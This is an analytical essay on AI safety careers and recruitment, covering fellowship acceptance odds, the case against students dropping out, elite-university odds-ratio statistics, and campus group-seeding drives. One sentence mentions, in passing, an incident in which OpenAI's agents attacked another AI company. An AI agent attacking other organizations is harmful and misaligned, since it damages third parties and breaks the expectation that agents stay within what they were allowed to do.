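Kairos's estimate of five to nine months for its most promising participants is much less reassuring than it seems. The estimate used to be longer, and Kairos attributes the speedup mainly to a stronger sense of urgency. It explains in a footnote that many more people are making "highly risky lateral moves into AI safety", such as dropping out of university to start work or leaving well-paid jobs to train full time.

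Beginners may reach useful work sooner because they give up more to get there, so the shorter estimate of five to nine months doesn't show that they now learn faster. Because the estimate already reflects people who dropped out, a recruiter who quoted it to persuade another student to drop out would be reasoning circularly.

### The odds of getting a place

Many students try to enter the field through a paid research fellowship. MATS, one of the best known, had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Of these, 804 got far enough to apply to particular mentors, mentors ranked 189, and 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, received offers. The offer rate was 6.4% for applicants who chose the empirical research track and 3.8% for those who chose policy and strategy, though many chose more than one track.

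MATS has become much harder to get into. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. The 2025 rate was about 7% among people who completed every stage of the application. Undergraduates also compete with older applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) puts 20% to 28% of applicants at doctoral level in the four rounds before summer 2026.

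Other programs can be even harder to get into. Zurek (2026) reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, from her then-unpublished research, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some programs have expanded to keep up with demand. Pivotal, another research fellowship, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and a contributor to *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guessed that such growth had kept acceptance rates across the field roughly constant for two years.

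Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding assessment and three on a work test. Fellowships ask similar questions, so some of this work can be reused, and yeedrag recommends polishing the MATS answers first and copying them into other forms.

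If a student applies to five programs with a 4% chance at each, and the decisions are independent, the chance of five rejections is 0.96^5, or about 81.5%. That leaves about an 18.5% chance of at least one offer. The student would need 17 such applications for an even chance of getting one.

The decisions are probably not fully independent, because the same missing qualification can lead to every application being rejected. Across the table, the average chance stays at 4% and only the relationship between the decisions changes.

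| Assumption about the five applications | Chance of at least one offer |
|---|---|
| Every applicant has a 4% chance each time, independently | 18.5% |
| Half of applicants have an 8% chance each time, the rest have none | 17.0% |
| One in five has a 20% chance each time, the rest have none | 13.4% |
| All five programs reach the same decision | 4.0% |

A student can also learn more from past rejections when applicants differ this much. In the one-in-five case, a student who has been rejected five times has only about a 1.5% chance on the sixth attempt, because by then the student is probably one of those with no chance. If every decision were independent, the chance would still be 4%.

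SPAR's admissions data offer a partial check on real applicants. Applicants choose which projects to apply to, and mentors judge each application separately. In fall 2025, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If people in these groups sent an average of 1.5, four and eight applications, the middle of each range, and each application had an independent chance of success, the first group's 13% rate would imply rates of 31% for the second group and 52% for the third, much higher than the actual rates.

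Independence could still explain the figures if nearly everyone sent a number of applications at one end of a range (two, three or six). More likely, applicants who fail with one mentor tend to fail with others, or people who send many applications include projects that don't suit them. Sending more applications still helps, and so does looking beyond famous mentors. One SPAR project drew 249 applications that fall, while another drew five.

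However, one rejection is not a reliable measure of a student's ability. MATS (2026) calls selection from applications "fundamentally noisy". In the three rounds it tested, applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. These results probably understate how much applications reveal, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, who were presumably more alike than the whole applicant pool.

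People who reapply do better than first-time applicants. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of new ones. MATS acknowledges that part of the gap may exist because people who came close are more likely to reapply. The figures are encouraging for someone who nearly got in, but are not much of a guide for someone who was rejected at the first screen.

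### Too few people to train them

A fellowship place is also temporary. The next MATS program provides a $19,200 stipend and free housing and food, but afterwards participants have to find a job, more funding or a way back to university. MATS says on its application page that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in the field. That proportion is high, but MATS is one of the most prestigious programs, and future alumni will face more competition.

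Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. In 2025, over a thousand people worked full time on risks from advanced AI, according to 80,000 Hours. The 2026 fellows may therefore outnumber everyone who worked full time in the field the year before. Some fellows already have jobs or will return to their degrees, and some complete more than one fellowship, which means far fewer than 2,000 will be looking for work. Even so, the field would have to grow very fast to employ most of those who are.

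Experienced people are in the shortest supply. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded, in Zurek's summary, that organizations have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they hire the rare junior applicants who can work alone. Zurek adds that progress in AI is shifting demand further towards senior people, and expects the need for juniors to fall.

Organizations also want more generalists, people who can run programs, manage staff and organize events. A think tank, IAPS, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised a job helping to run the fellowship. This shortage may not help a sociable student who isn't a researcher, because many generalist jobs already attract hundreds of applicants whom the employer considers unsuitable, and Zurek describes senior operations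 staff as especially scarce. Employers who want both experience and commitment to the cause mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who lack that commitment.

If students leave university now, they join a group the field already has plenty of. They might become the kind of people it lacks if they first finish a doctorate or spend five years managing engineers, provided there is still time.

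An invented example shows how much depends on that last condition. Suppose a student who leaves now becomes useful in nine months, the top of Kairos's range, while one who finishes a degree first becomes useful in two and a half years but then gets 25% more done each year. If both are certain of finding a post, leaving produces more work only if AI takes over the work within nine and a half years. If the student who leaves has a one in five chance of a post and the graduate has two in five, leaving produces more work on average only if AI takes over within about three years and eight months.

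Under these assumptions, a student who trusts the 2028 forecast should leave, and one who trusts the median expert's forecast should stay. Many students will be unsure which forecast to trust, and an actual offer matters more to them than further argument about dates.

### Taking leave and dropping out

A student on leave usually keeps a place at the university, while one who withdraws may have to apply for readmission. Rules differ, and even a leave can endanger a scholarship or a visa. A leave also delays graduation, which matters more to students who support relatives or are paying off loans. But if the new plan fails, a leave does far less harm than dropping out.

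A student can apply to the MATS winter program, stay enrolled all autumn, and request leave only after receiving an offer. MATS took applications until September 6, sends offers in early to mid-November, and starts the program on January 19, 2027.

Adam Kaufman took time off from Harvard after he and Redwood Research had tried working together. He met Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, at a retreat held by Harvard's AI safety group. After talking to him, Kaufman applied to MATS and did the program at Redwood. He enjoyed it so much that he took leave from Harvard, and he has worked at Redwood ever since.

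Other people whose stories Bergal collected also paused their studies. Max Nadeau took a semester off for his internship at Redwood and went back to graduate. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate, took part in MATS and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Rachel Weinberg spent a semester studying AI safety and decided she wasn't interested in research. Taking a leave let her find this out without giving up her degree. She worked as a web developer for a while and later started The Curve, a conference about AI.

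Alice Blair went further and left MIT, where she had enrolled in 2023. She told Forbes she was worried she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI", according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. She thought the way companies are building AI would probably lead to human extinction. Blair became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to return to MIT. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been involved in the university's AI safety club, sympathized with her reasoning.

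Nothing in that account suggests that an organizer pressured Blair. She had gone to MIT hoping to meet people who wanted to make AI safe, and was apparently disappointed. A student can decide on her own to drop out after reading forecasts, which limits how much of the trend one can blame on campus groups. Her job also doesn't prove that dropping out was wise, since she might have found similar work with a degree.

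Declining a job is easier to reverse than dropping out, but how much easier depends on what the student does instead. Published research impresses employers in many fields. Running a fellowship or a student group helps a résumé less outside AI safety. 80,000 Hours also warns that moving from research or policy into recruitment is easier than moving back.

One reader of Bergal's essay suggested that donors insure people against this risk. Bergal's team would promise chosen people who left their jobs to start recruitment projects a stipend of $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they failed and couldn't find other decent work. The reader expected the promise to cost little, because most of them would soon find a job. At worst, it would cost $120,000 to $300,000 per person.

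The proposal was for people with careers, but it suits students better. A donor who believes that leaving university is easy to reverse could promise to cover the cost of going back, including any lost scholarship. If the donor is right, few students will claim the money. If the donor thinks the promise would be too expensive, students should hear that before they leave.

### How programs reject people

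With acceptance rates this low, many more applicants receive a rejection letter than an offer. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, compares rejection letters from more than 20 organizations. Its author, who has received a fair number of rejections, describes them as discouraging and worries that good people give up on the field.

The post sorts rejected applicants into four kinds: people who would have got in if there had been more places, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong track, and people who might not be suitable even after training. Most organizations send them all the same letter. Nearly all of the organizations invite people to reapply, and almost half recommend courses from BlueDot Impact, which frustrates applicants who have already taken them.

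Some programs treat rejected applicants better. ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions of its rejection letter and suggests that overqualified applicants become teachers. MATS gave one person who reached its third stage long comments on a work test, and a language model wrote much of the text. Horizon, which places people in policy jobs, invites its strongest rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

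The post mainly aims to keep applicants in the field, which is right for those who were nearly accepted but doubtful for those with little chance. The post suggests sending applicants with little chance a standard letter with a list of resources, the same kind of letter that people who need more training would get. Someone with no realistic chance could then spend two years taking courses and reapplying, with polite encouragement each time.

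In reply to the complaint about pressure, one commenter said that Kairos used its decision emails to nudge people whose strengths might lie elsewhere to consider other options, and to encourage those who might read too much into a rejection. The commenter thought that very capable people often stay out of AI safety because they feel like impostors, so any message about talent has to balance these two aims. This is sensible, but it requires a program to tell the two groups apart, and the MATS analysis suggests that programs often can't.

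Programs could at least tell applicants where they ranked. SPAR already has a separate letter for rejected applicants in its top 10%. It publicly advises applicants that rejection "isn't a judgment on your potential to contribute to AI safety" and that the gap between accepted and rejected applicants can be small, but also that some rejected applicants do need more training. A student deciding whether to extend a leave needs to know which group they are in. One who learns they ranked in the bottom half can return to class in time for the next semester.

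### Students for whom it went wrong

Very little is known about students who changed their plans and regretted it. One graduate of Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, wrote that they had expected the next stage to be fairly easy to reach, but spent the following six months applying to fellowships without success. Such accounts are rare, perhaps because people who leave a field seldom keep posting in its forums.

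Programs mostly look for successes when they measure their results. In 2026 Kairos had an AI agent search for past participants who now work full time in AI safety, and its staff checked the results. They found about 80 at organizations that met their standards. Kairos believes its programs were the main reason a large fraction of them work in the field. The search wasn't designed to find people who had left university, failed to get a job and gone home.

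The same is true of MATS's figure for alumni in the field. The other 25% may be happily employed elsewhere or back in graduate school, and nobody outside MATS can tell how many of them gave up a degree or a job to take part. Alumni figures also exclude people who gave something up to apply and didn't get in.

Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database through which programs can share information about participants and job applicants who consent. Employers would use it to find promising people, and Kairos also hopes to use it to track what recruitment programs achieve. Applicants will be able to see their own records and add to them. Kairos could ask them whether they had left a university or a job to apply, and ask again two years later whether they had gone back. Organizers could then tell future students how often people who leave end up going back.

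## Where AI safety researchers studied

If graduates of elite universities do better than others once they enter AI safety, donors have a reason to keep recruiting them. Nobody has published a dataset that could show whether they do. The closest is the funder's 2020 survey, but its advisers picked the 217 respondents, some of whom worked on biosecurity or other risks instead of AI. Any count also depends on how the researcher defines success and which university they record for each person.

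### What counts as success

Success can mean having a job in AI safety, being cited, or leading an organization, and each measure picks out different people. A count of jobs may leave out independent researchers, who were 29% of the respondents to MATS's 2024 alumni survey. A count of publications depends on what counts as a publication. In the same survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, but the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum.

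MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracks what participants published after the program. In a round that had ended about two years earlier, 26 of 42 people had at least one publication, and the average was 33 citations. In a round that had ended about six months earlier, 12 of 87 had published, and the average was about two citations. Citations take time to build up, so this difference doesn't mean the earlier participants were better researchers.

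A list of highly cited researchers mostly contains people who entered the field years ago, and the same is probably true of a list of leaders. Far fewer campuses had AI safety groups then, so a high share of elite-university graduates on either list might only reflect where recruiters used to work. A count of people in their first safety job would better reflect recruitment now, but it would include many who won't stay in the field.

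### First degree or last degree

In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy found that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Of all respondents, 44% had attended one as undergraduates, and another 17% had started elsewhere and attended one as graduate students. That 17% is about three in ten of the respondents who started outside the top 15.

Campus groups mostly recruit undergraduates, so the 44% is more relevant than the 61% to the case for recruiting Harvard freshmen. The 61% includes people who were freshmen at other universities.

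People may also choose a graduate school because they have already entered the field. Open Philanthropy notes that Oxford's popularity with graduate students in the survey is probably related to two research centers there, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. The centers gave people who already cared about these risks a reason to move there. A student's college can also affect where they do graduate study. Economists who studied waitlisted applicants found that attending an Ivy League college or one of its closest peers, instead of a highly selective public university, nearly doubled a student's chances of going to an elite graduate school.

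The result also depends on which universities are on the list. Open Philanthropy made the list by averaging two world rankings, which leave out colleges that teach only undergraduates, so a graduate of Williams or Swarthmore counts as non-elite unless they later studied at a listed university. Adding Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy considered the most important plausible change to the list, would raise the 61% to 66%.

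The survey also shows that where researchers studied can be a misleading guide to what recruited them. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, and about 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge. MIT had about 4,500 undergraduates and the other two about 12,000 each, so an MIT undergraduate was roughly twice as likely to be in the survey. But respondents gave far more credit to the student groups at Oxford and Cambridge than to MIT's, so many of the MIT respondents evidently entered the field without much help from a student group.

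Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, while Harvard's and Stanford's were closer to those of Oxford and Cambridge. Selectivity can't explain the difference between Harvard and Yale, since they are about equally hard to get into. The difference may be due to chance, as 7% of 217 is only about 15 people.

### The wider EA surveys

A high share of elite-university graduates among successful people means little without their share among everyone who could have succeeded. The best available comparison is the EA Survey, which anyone involved in effective altruism can take. Using its own list of top-15 universities, Open Philanthropy found that about 15% of respondents to the 2019 survey had been undergraduates at one of them.

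Rethink Priorities' 2020 survey of the effective altruism movement received 2,166 valid responses and covered every university a respondent had attended. Oxford and Cambridge together accounted for 8.7%, compared with 7.7% the year before, when the question covered only first degrees. Rethink Priorities described the number from elite universities as disproportionately large, but cautioned that nobody knows how well its sample represents the movement.

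In the 2022 forum debate that Lemien started, a commenter concluded from the 2020 results that more than a third of respondents came from Oxford, Cambridge or a top-20 university, more than twice Open Philanthropy's 15%. Most of the gap probably comes from definitions, because the commenter used a longer list of universities and the 2020 question included graduate study. If the commenter added up the shares for each university, anyone who had attended two of them was also counted twice.

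These surveys cover people in EA. A student who joined a dedicated AI safety group in 2025 may never have taken an EA survey, and nobody has asked a comparable sample of AI safety group members where they study.

### The odds-ratio test

To find out whether elite recruits do better, one can compare two groups: the people who succeeded and everyone who was recruited. If a fraction *s* of the successful people and a fraction *r* of all recruits have an elite background, the odds ratio is

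[*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*r* / (1 − *r*)].

If half of the successful people and half of the recruits attended elite universities, the ratio is 1 and elite recruits have no advantage. If 70% of the recruits but only 50% of the successful people did, the odds of having attended one are about 2.33 among the recruits and 1 among the successful people, so the ratio is about 0.43.

Suppose, for example, that recruiters bring in 1,000 people, 700 of them from elite universities, and that 50 succeed, 25 from each group. An elite recruit has a 3.6% chance of success (25 in 700), and another recruit has an 8.3% chance (25 in 300). Dividing the first chance by the second also gives 0.43. This always works when the comparison group is everyone recruited, so the ratio says how many times as likely an elite recruit is to succeed. (Statisticians more often compare successes with failures. That would give 0.41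 here, and the two versions are close whenever success is rare.)

In this example, recruits from elite universities succeeded less than half as often as the others, even though they made up half of the successful people. Their share of the successes is therefore not a good argument for recruiting there.

With 44% of its respondents from top-15 universities, the 2020 survey could support almost any conclusion, depending on who was recruited.

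| Elite share of everyone recruited | Odds ratio if 44% of successful people are elite |
|---|---|
| 15% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 1.8 |
| 44% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.3 |

The 15% in the top row is the EA Survey figure. Taken at face value, it means EAs with elite first degrees were about four and a half times as likely as other EAs to reach the funder's list. An advantage that large would strongly support recruiting at elite universities.

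But EA Survey respondents aren't recruits. They include people who give to malaria charities and have no interest in working on AI, and many never joined a student group. The ratio also depends on how elite is defined. It drops to about 3 when the 61% who had studied at a top-15 university at any level are compared with the commenter's figure of about a third, although the two lists of universities don't match.

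The way Open Philanthropy found its respondents is a bigger problem. Its advisers were probably more likely to know of people who had studied near them or worked at the same research center. The ratio is only about 2.3 for Oxford and Cambridge, but roughly 5 for the other 13 universities on the list. Graduates of Oxford and Cambridge are unlikely to be that much less able than graduates of the other 13. Open Philanthropy noticed the discrepancy and suggested that it might come from its selectivity, its focus on the long-term future, or "who we happen to know", but wasn't sure how. If the advisers' contacts explain much of the discrepancy, they may also explain much of the ratio of 4.5.

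Another comparison in the survey doesn't rely on the EA Survey. People with first degrees from top-15 universities made up 44% of respondents, and also 44% of the total when Open Philanthropy weighted respondents by the expected value of their careers. On average, the funder therefore expected about as much from them as from the other respondents.

That is only the funder's guess, and it covers people who had already passed a demanding test. Elite graduates could be much more likely to pass the test and still be no better than the others who passed. A donor deciding where to recruit needs to know how likely each student is to pass. But the equal weights are evidence against favoring elite graduates among people already established in the field.

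### What the ratio would leave out

Even a correct odds ratio would not settle where to recruit. If elite recruits were twice as likely to succeed, some of that advantage could come from the money and attention they received, since the Harvard and MIT groups have had far more of both than an ordinary group. Employers might also prefer an applicant with a Harvard degree to an equally good one from elsewhere, in which case a count of jobs would partly measure employers' preferences.

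Cost also matters. If recruiters spent four times as much on each recruit from an elite university as on each recruit from elsewhere, and the elite recruits succeeded twice as often, recruiting at elite universities would produce half as many successes per dollar.

A ratio below 1 would be just as hard to interpret, because students who join at an ordinary university may have passed a stricter filter. One commenter on *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools* bet that people who finish an introductory EA course have higher test scores than others on the same campus, and was more confident of this at big universities with a wide range of scores than at the top ten. If that is right, the few students who finish the course at a large public university could easily be as able as those who finish it at Princeton, but the next hundred recruited there might not be.

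The test therefore works best on people who entered the same program with similar qualifications. MATS and SPAR are the obvious places to try it.

### What the training programs record

MATS has published 31 analyses of its applicants and participants, but its summary reports no results by university. The closest variable is the level of a person's highest degree, so a bachelor's from MIT counts the same as one from an open-admission college.

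MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested this variable and others, including a coding test and, in later rounds, reviewers' scores, as predictors of mentors' ratings. The ratings averaged domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its goals. No application item was a strong predictor in all three rounds, though each round had only 55 to 67 people. University prestige could in principle predict what these items missed, but much of a mentor's rating depends on factors that arise after admission, such as how well the project and mentor suit the participant.

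According to MATS, a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in the separate scores mentors give, which it calls a halo effect. If a famous university contributes to a good impression, it could raise all the scores at once. Anyone comparing these ratings with university background would need a second measure that didn't depend on the mentor's opinion.

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the number of men and women who applied in each of four rounds and the number who met the mentors' standard. Across those rounds, 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) and 77 of 989 women (7.8%) met it, a ratio of 1.05. MATS had to use a substitute measure in two of the rounds, and some people may have applied more than once. MATS could publish the same figures for applicants with a first degree from a top-15 university and those with one from elsewhere, which would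 show whether the two groups met the standard at different rates. Comparing their later success would also require the number of participants from each group and how many of them went on to succeed.

MATS would need a worldwide list of elite universities to count how many of its fellows attended one, because about half of them are international. If it used a list of elite American universities, it would put a graduate of Oxford or Tsinghua in the same category as someone from an unselective college.

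If students from elite universities turned out to be more successful applicants to MATS, personal connections might explain some of their advantage. Among the types of reference an applicant could have, one from someone at an AI safety organization was most strongly associated with admission. Students whose campus groups run retreats with working researchers have a much better chance of getting such a reference. These references were only modestly associated with mentors' later ratings, and most of that association disappeared once MATS took other information into account.

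A program like MATS may also make a person's original university matter less. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what had helped participants, 32 people chose improved skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A résumé, connections and references are much of what a famous university provides, and they are presumably worth more to someone who lacks them. Nobody has checked whether graduates of little-known universities gain more from the program.

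SPAR publishes even less about where its participants studied. The program, which Kairos now runs, grew out of a 2023 project by Berkeley's student group, with 12 researchers and 38 participants "from UC Berkeley and beyond". Its organizers planned to open it to other universities that fall. For spring 2026, SPAR listed Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and MIT among the places where its mentors work, which may not be where they studied. Affiliations on research papers have the same limitation. An author listed under MIT may be a postdoctoral researcher with a first degree from a small college.

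Public biographies could fill part of the gap if someone collected them by a fixed rule, such as recording where everyone on the research staff pages of ten named organizations on a given day took a first degree. Missing entries would be a problem because people may be more likely to mention a well-known university. The count would also give only *s*. To get *r*, groups and programs would have to release the universities of everyone they recruited, including those who left.

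### Individual careers

Career stories show how easily a person can change categories, though not how common a path is. Ryan Kidd, who leads MATS, co-organized the EA group at the University of Queensland while doing a physics doctorate there. His interest moved from climate activism to nuclear winter and then to AI. Two research organizations rejected his applications before he joined the MATS pilot. Afterwards he sent one of the organizers a document on how he would improve the program, and they invited him to join the team.

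Under a top-15 cutoff, Kidd is a success from outside the elite. But Queensland usually places in or near the top 50 of the QS world ranking, so a looser definition of "elite" would include him. His path also went through MATS, which Stanford students had started. His career is good evidence that someone from Queensland can lead an important organization, but weaker evidence that the field would have found him without any activity at Stanford.

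The Harvard group's alumni had more of these opportunities nearby. Gabriel Wu, who joined the dining-hall discussions before Harvard had a formal AI safety group, received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, when he arrived as a freshman. He attended a long workshop in California and, the following winter, a research bootcamp where he met people around Constellation, the research center in Berkeley. He applied for an internship at Redwood Research, later directed the Harvard group, and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Adam Kaufman took leave from Harvard to work at Redwood, so he would count as elite in a survey of where people studied but might not if the survey asked where they graduated.

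Other careers are hard to classify for the reason the 2020 survey suggests. *2024 Mentors*, a page from the research fellowship ERA, describes Chris Byrd, who works on AI governance at RAND. He was an undergraduate at Virginia Commonwealth University, which is not very selective, before doing graduate study at two selective universities, Tsinghua and Johns Hopkins. A recruiter who visited only elite colleges would have missed him as an undergraduate, but a count by latest degree would include him among elite university graduates.

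*Our People*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, lists Stuart Russell's degree from Oxford in 1982 and doctorate from Stanford in 1986. Campus AI safety groups did not exist until decades later, so counting him would raise the share of successful researchers who attended elite universities without showing what recruitment at Oxford or Stanford achieves.

### Who chooses the success stories

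Readers mostly learn about such careers from organizations that want to show their work succeeds. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving collected nine career stories, including Kidd's, Wu's and Kaufman's. At least five of the nine people had been students at Harvard, Oxford or Cambridge. MATS has featured Joseph Bloom, a former participant who became head of model transparency at the British government's AI Security Institute. He recommends the program as the best way to "rapidly upskill and build a network". He may well be right, but MATS would be unlikely to feature a participant who was disappointed with the program.

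Stories like these would come mostly from elite universities even if students everywhere did equally well. If recruiters reached 1,000 students at elite universities and 100 elsewhere, and 2% of each group succeeded, there would be 20 successes from elite universities and two from elsewhere. A funder picking nine of these 22 at random would usually get eight or nine from elite universities, and a reader could easily conclude that other universities produce almost no successes.

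MATS also has a reason to feature people from unexpected places, since it tells applicants that it welcomes those whom "traditional pipelines may overlook". One vivid story about such a person could make that path look much more common than it is.

MATS did better than most programs in its 2024 survey by asking alumni whether the program had harmed them and publishing some of the answers. One said the experience had been slightly negative and left them feeling out of place in the AI safety community. Another, answering a separate question about career plans, wrote that they had applied for safety jobs for years and were starting to doubt that getting one would do much good. MATS didn't say where either had studied.

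## Whether talent outside elite universities is being overlooked

Success stories leave out the people recruiters overlooked. Able people outside elite universities can be overlooked in three ways. They may never learn that they could work on AI safety, they may apply to a program that rejects them and accepts someone no better, or they may get in but receive less mentoring, money or travel than other participants.

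People who say the field overlooks talent seldom specify whether they mean that recruiters never reach able students, that programs wrongly reject them, or that programs treat people unequally. Each claim needs its own evidence. Showing that recruiters never reach able students would require questioning students on campuses without a group. Showing that programs wrongly reject people would require knowing how well the rejected applicants would have done. Unequal treatment would show up in a program's own records of who got which mentor and what it spent on them. The remedies also differ. A new campus group may help a student who has never heard of the field, but it won't correct a bad admissions test or get anyone a visa.

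### Students whom nobody reaches

Most of the top 100 American universities have no AI safety group, and nobody seems to have surveyed students at universities without one, so the evidence on whether recruiters reach them is indirect. Kairos reports that applications to SPAR, its online research program, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many people told Kairos that recent events had sparked their interest, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company. Students at Ohio State can follow that kind of news as easily as students at Harvard, so a student is much less likely to have missed the whole subject now than in 2022.

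A student can worry about AI without knowing that a nonprofit pays for student groups. Chin and Rodskog of the AI Safety Seeding Initiative argue that a group now starts only when a single student knows about AI safety without a group to explain it, knows that support such as Pathfinder exists, and has the drive to found a group.

If one student in 20 meets each of the three conditions, and the conditions are unrelated, then one in 8,000 meets all three. That is five people at a university of 40,000 and probably nobody at a college of 2,000. Telling every student about the available support would raise the figure to one in 400, or 100 people at the university and five at the college. The real gain would be smaller, because students who know about AI safety are more likely than others to know about the support. Still, the Seeding Initiative is hoping for roughly this gain.

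### How the Seeding Initiative finds founders

The Initiative began its search in July 2026. Chin and Rodskog bet that capable founders already exist at universities without groups. Some have never thought of starting one, and others are put off by what the role demands. A founder has to speak in public and become the campus's "AI safety person", usually alone, and the students best suited to this are often busy with other ambitious plans.

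The Initiative searches for candidates on LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit, and the chat servers where people discuss AI safety. It also asks for referrals and tells people to have a low bar for making them. Even a student with no interest in AI can help by posting on a campus mailing list. Each candidate has a 20-minute call, with no preparation, to check whether they share the Initiative's goals, understand the subject, take initiative and have enough time. The Initiative helps those who pass find co-organizers, build a website, plan the group and apply to Pathfinder. For especially promising groups, it may keep advising through the fall, and its staff or volunteers from other groups may do some of the organizing.

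This search takes little effort, which makes it the right way to test a guess about who could be found. But an interviewer can't learn much from a 20-minute call about how a founder will treat a student who disagrees. CEA's interviewers, by comparison, tested EA organizers with several counterarguments. The search will also mostly find people who have already left some trace of an interest in AI safety. It is therefore better for turning interested students into organizers than for reaching people who have never heard of the field, which will be the new group's job.

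CEA tried something similar for EA groups. It opened a two-week online starter program to more universities than it could fully support. CEA reports that 81 took part and 56 of them were accepted into its main program for new groups. So a program can take in many groups first and screen them afterwards, though the figures don't show how many of the 56 lasted.

The Seeding Initiative had only 12 days to find founders in its first round, from its announcement on July 16 to the Pathfinder application deadline on July 28, when most students were away from campus. By early December it did not appear to have published how many founders it had found or how many got into Pathfinder. The clearest public sign of an effect is the attempt to restart the group at Penn.

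### A longer list of selective schools

The Initiative's 36 priority schools include Ohio State, Penn State and Michigan State, which are far larger and less selective than Harvard or MIT, and two historically Black institutions, Howard and Spelman. But they also include Duke, Penn, Johns Hopkins and Williams, which already get plenty of attention from American elites. The list has no community colleges or regional state universities. It expands the set of schools where recruiters look, but is still based on the assumption that they should look at selective ones.

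The list is also odd if the main goal is to reach more people. By rough enrollment figures, its eight biggest state universities have about 400,000 students in total, while its 11 small colleges have about 20,000. Three of the small colleges, Pomona, Harvey Mudd and Claremont McKenna, are next to one another and could easily share a group. Including so many small colleges makes sense only if their students are much more likely than Ohio State's to be interested and able, or if groups are much easier to start there, and Chin and Rodskog don't argue for either.

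The project was, however, open to leads from universities that weren't on its priority list. When a reader of *Help us launch AI safety university groups* asked whether it was only for the United States, the reply was that it would take leads from any university, including foreign and unlisted ones, and would at least put those students in touch with someone who could help.

Chin and Rodskog call two groups outside the highest tier strong, those at Wisconsin–Madison and Boston University, but give no membership or job figures for either. Both universities are quite selective, and Boston University is just across the river from MIT, so its members can easily attend events there. Wisconsin is the better example because it is a big public university far from any center of AI safety work. Jeremy Kintana, a former director of the Wisconsin group, now works at Kairos and advises the Initiative.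 Rodskog founded the group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. So at least some people from outside the top tier have gone on to help decide where new groups start.

### An open call for meetups

In August 2026, Scott Alexander partnered with Nest, the Network for EA Support and Training, to ask readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to host effective altruism (EA) meetups at colleges that had no EA group. Hosts only had to submit a time and place through a form and turn up with a sign. They didn't have to be students, and they could stop after one meetup. Alexander guessed that between zero and fifty people would come, and advised hosts at small schools to bring a friend or a book.

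These are EA meetups, so they relate to AI safety only indirectly. Nest's founders, Matt Reardon and Sarah Bluhm, want groups where people form their own views, rather than groups that recruit for particular fields. But Alexander gave the nearness of AGI as a reason for the drive, and he invited campus AI safety groups to host meetups where no EA group existed.

The drive was also less egalitarian than its entry form suggested. Reardon and Bluhm planned to concentrate on seven universities, with grants of up to $20,000 for group expenses, because they think such universities have the highest concentrations of intellectually lively young people. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 448* then listed the 19 colleges where Nest most wanted an organizer, including MIT, Harvard, Caltech, Duke, Dartmouth and Williams.

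The call produced hosts for 79 meetups in 15 countries, 55 of them in the United States, which Astral Codex Ten announced in *College EA Meetups Everywhere*. The sites included Harvard and Stanford but also Central Washington University, Florida Atlantic, Kansas, two universities in Ghana and one in Nigeria. Astral Codex Ten later added Seville, Santa Catarina in Brazil, and Carnegie Mellon. With Carnegie Mellon, 15 of Nest's 19 priority colleges had a host.

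These results offer a rough check on the Seeding Initiative's bet, because many of the same schools were open to both searches.

| Schools on the Seeding Initiative's list | Number | Had a host for an EA meetup |
|---|---|---|
| Universities usually in or near the national top 30 | 9 | 7 |
| Other universities | 16 | 5 |
| Small colleges | 11 | 1 |

An open call found someone at 13 of the 36 schools, which supports the claim that willing people exist where no AI safety group does. But the people it found were mainly at the most selective universities, and none were at Ohio State, Howard or Spelman. This may be because fewer people there are interested, or because fewer of them read Astral Codex Ten. To find out which, a recruiter would have to advertise at Howard some other way, perhaps through its computer science department.

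A campus with a meetup host also doesn't necessarily have an established group. Caltech's host wanted to revive EA there and asked for help with further events. The host at Johns Hopkins hadn't yet been able to register a club. Columbia's EA chapter, which had paid organizers a few years earlier, was waiting for the university to recognize it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 454*, from October, gave only a change of time and place for one meetup, and no attendance figures seem to have followed. The most useful figure will be how many of these places still have meetings next fall.

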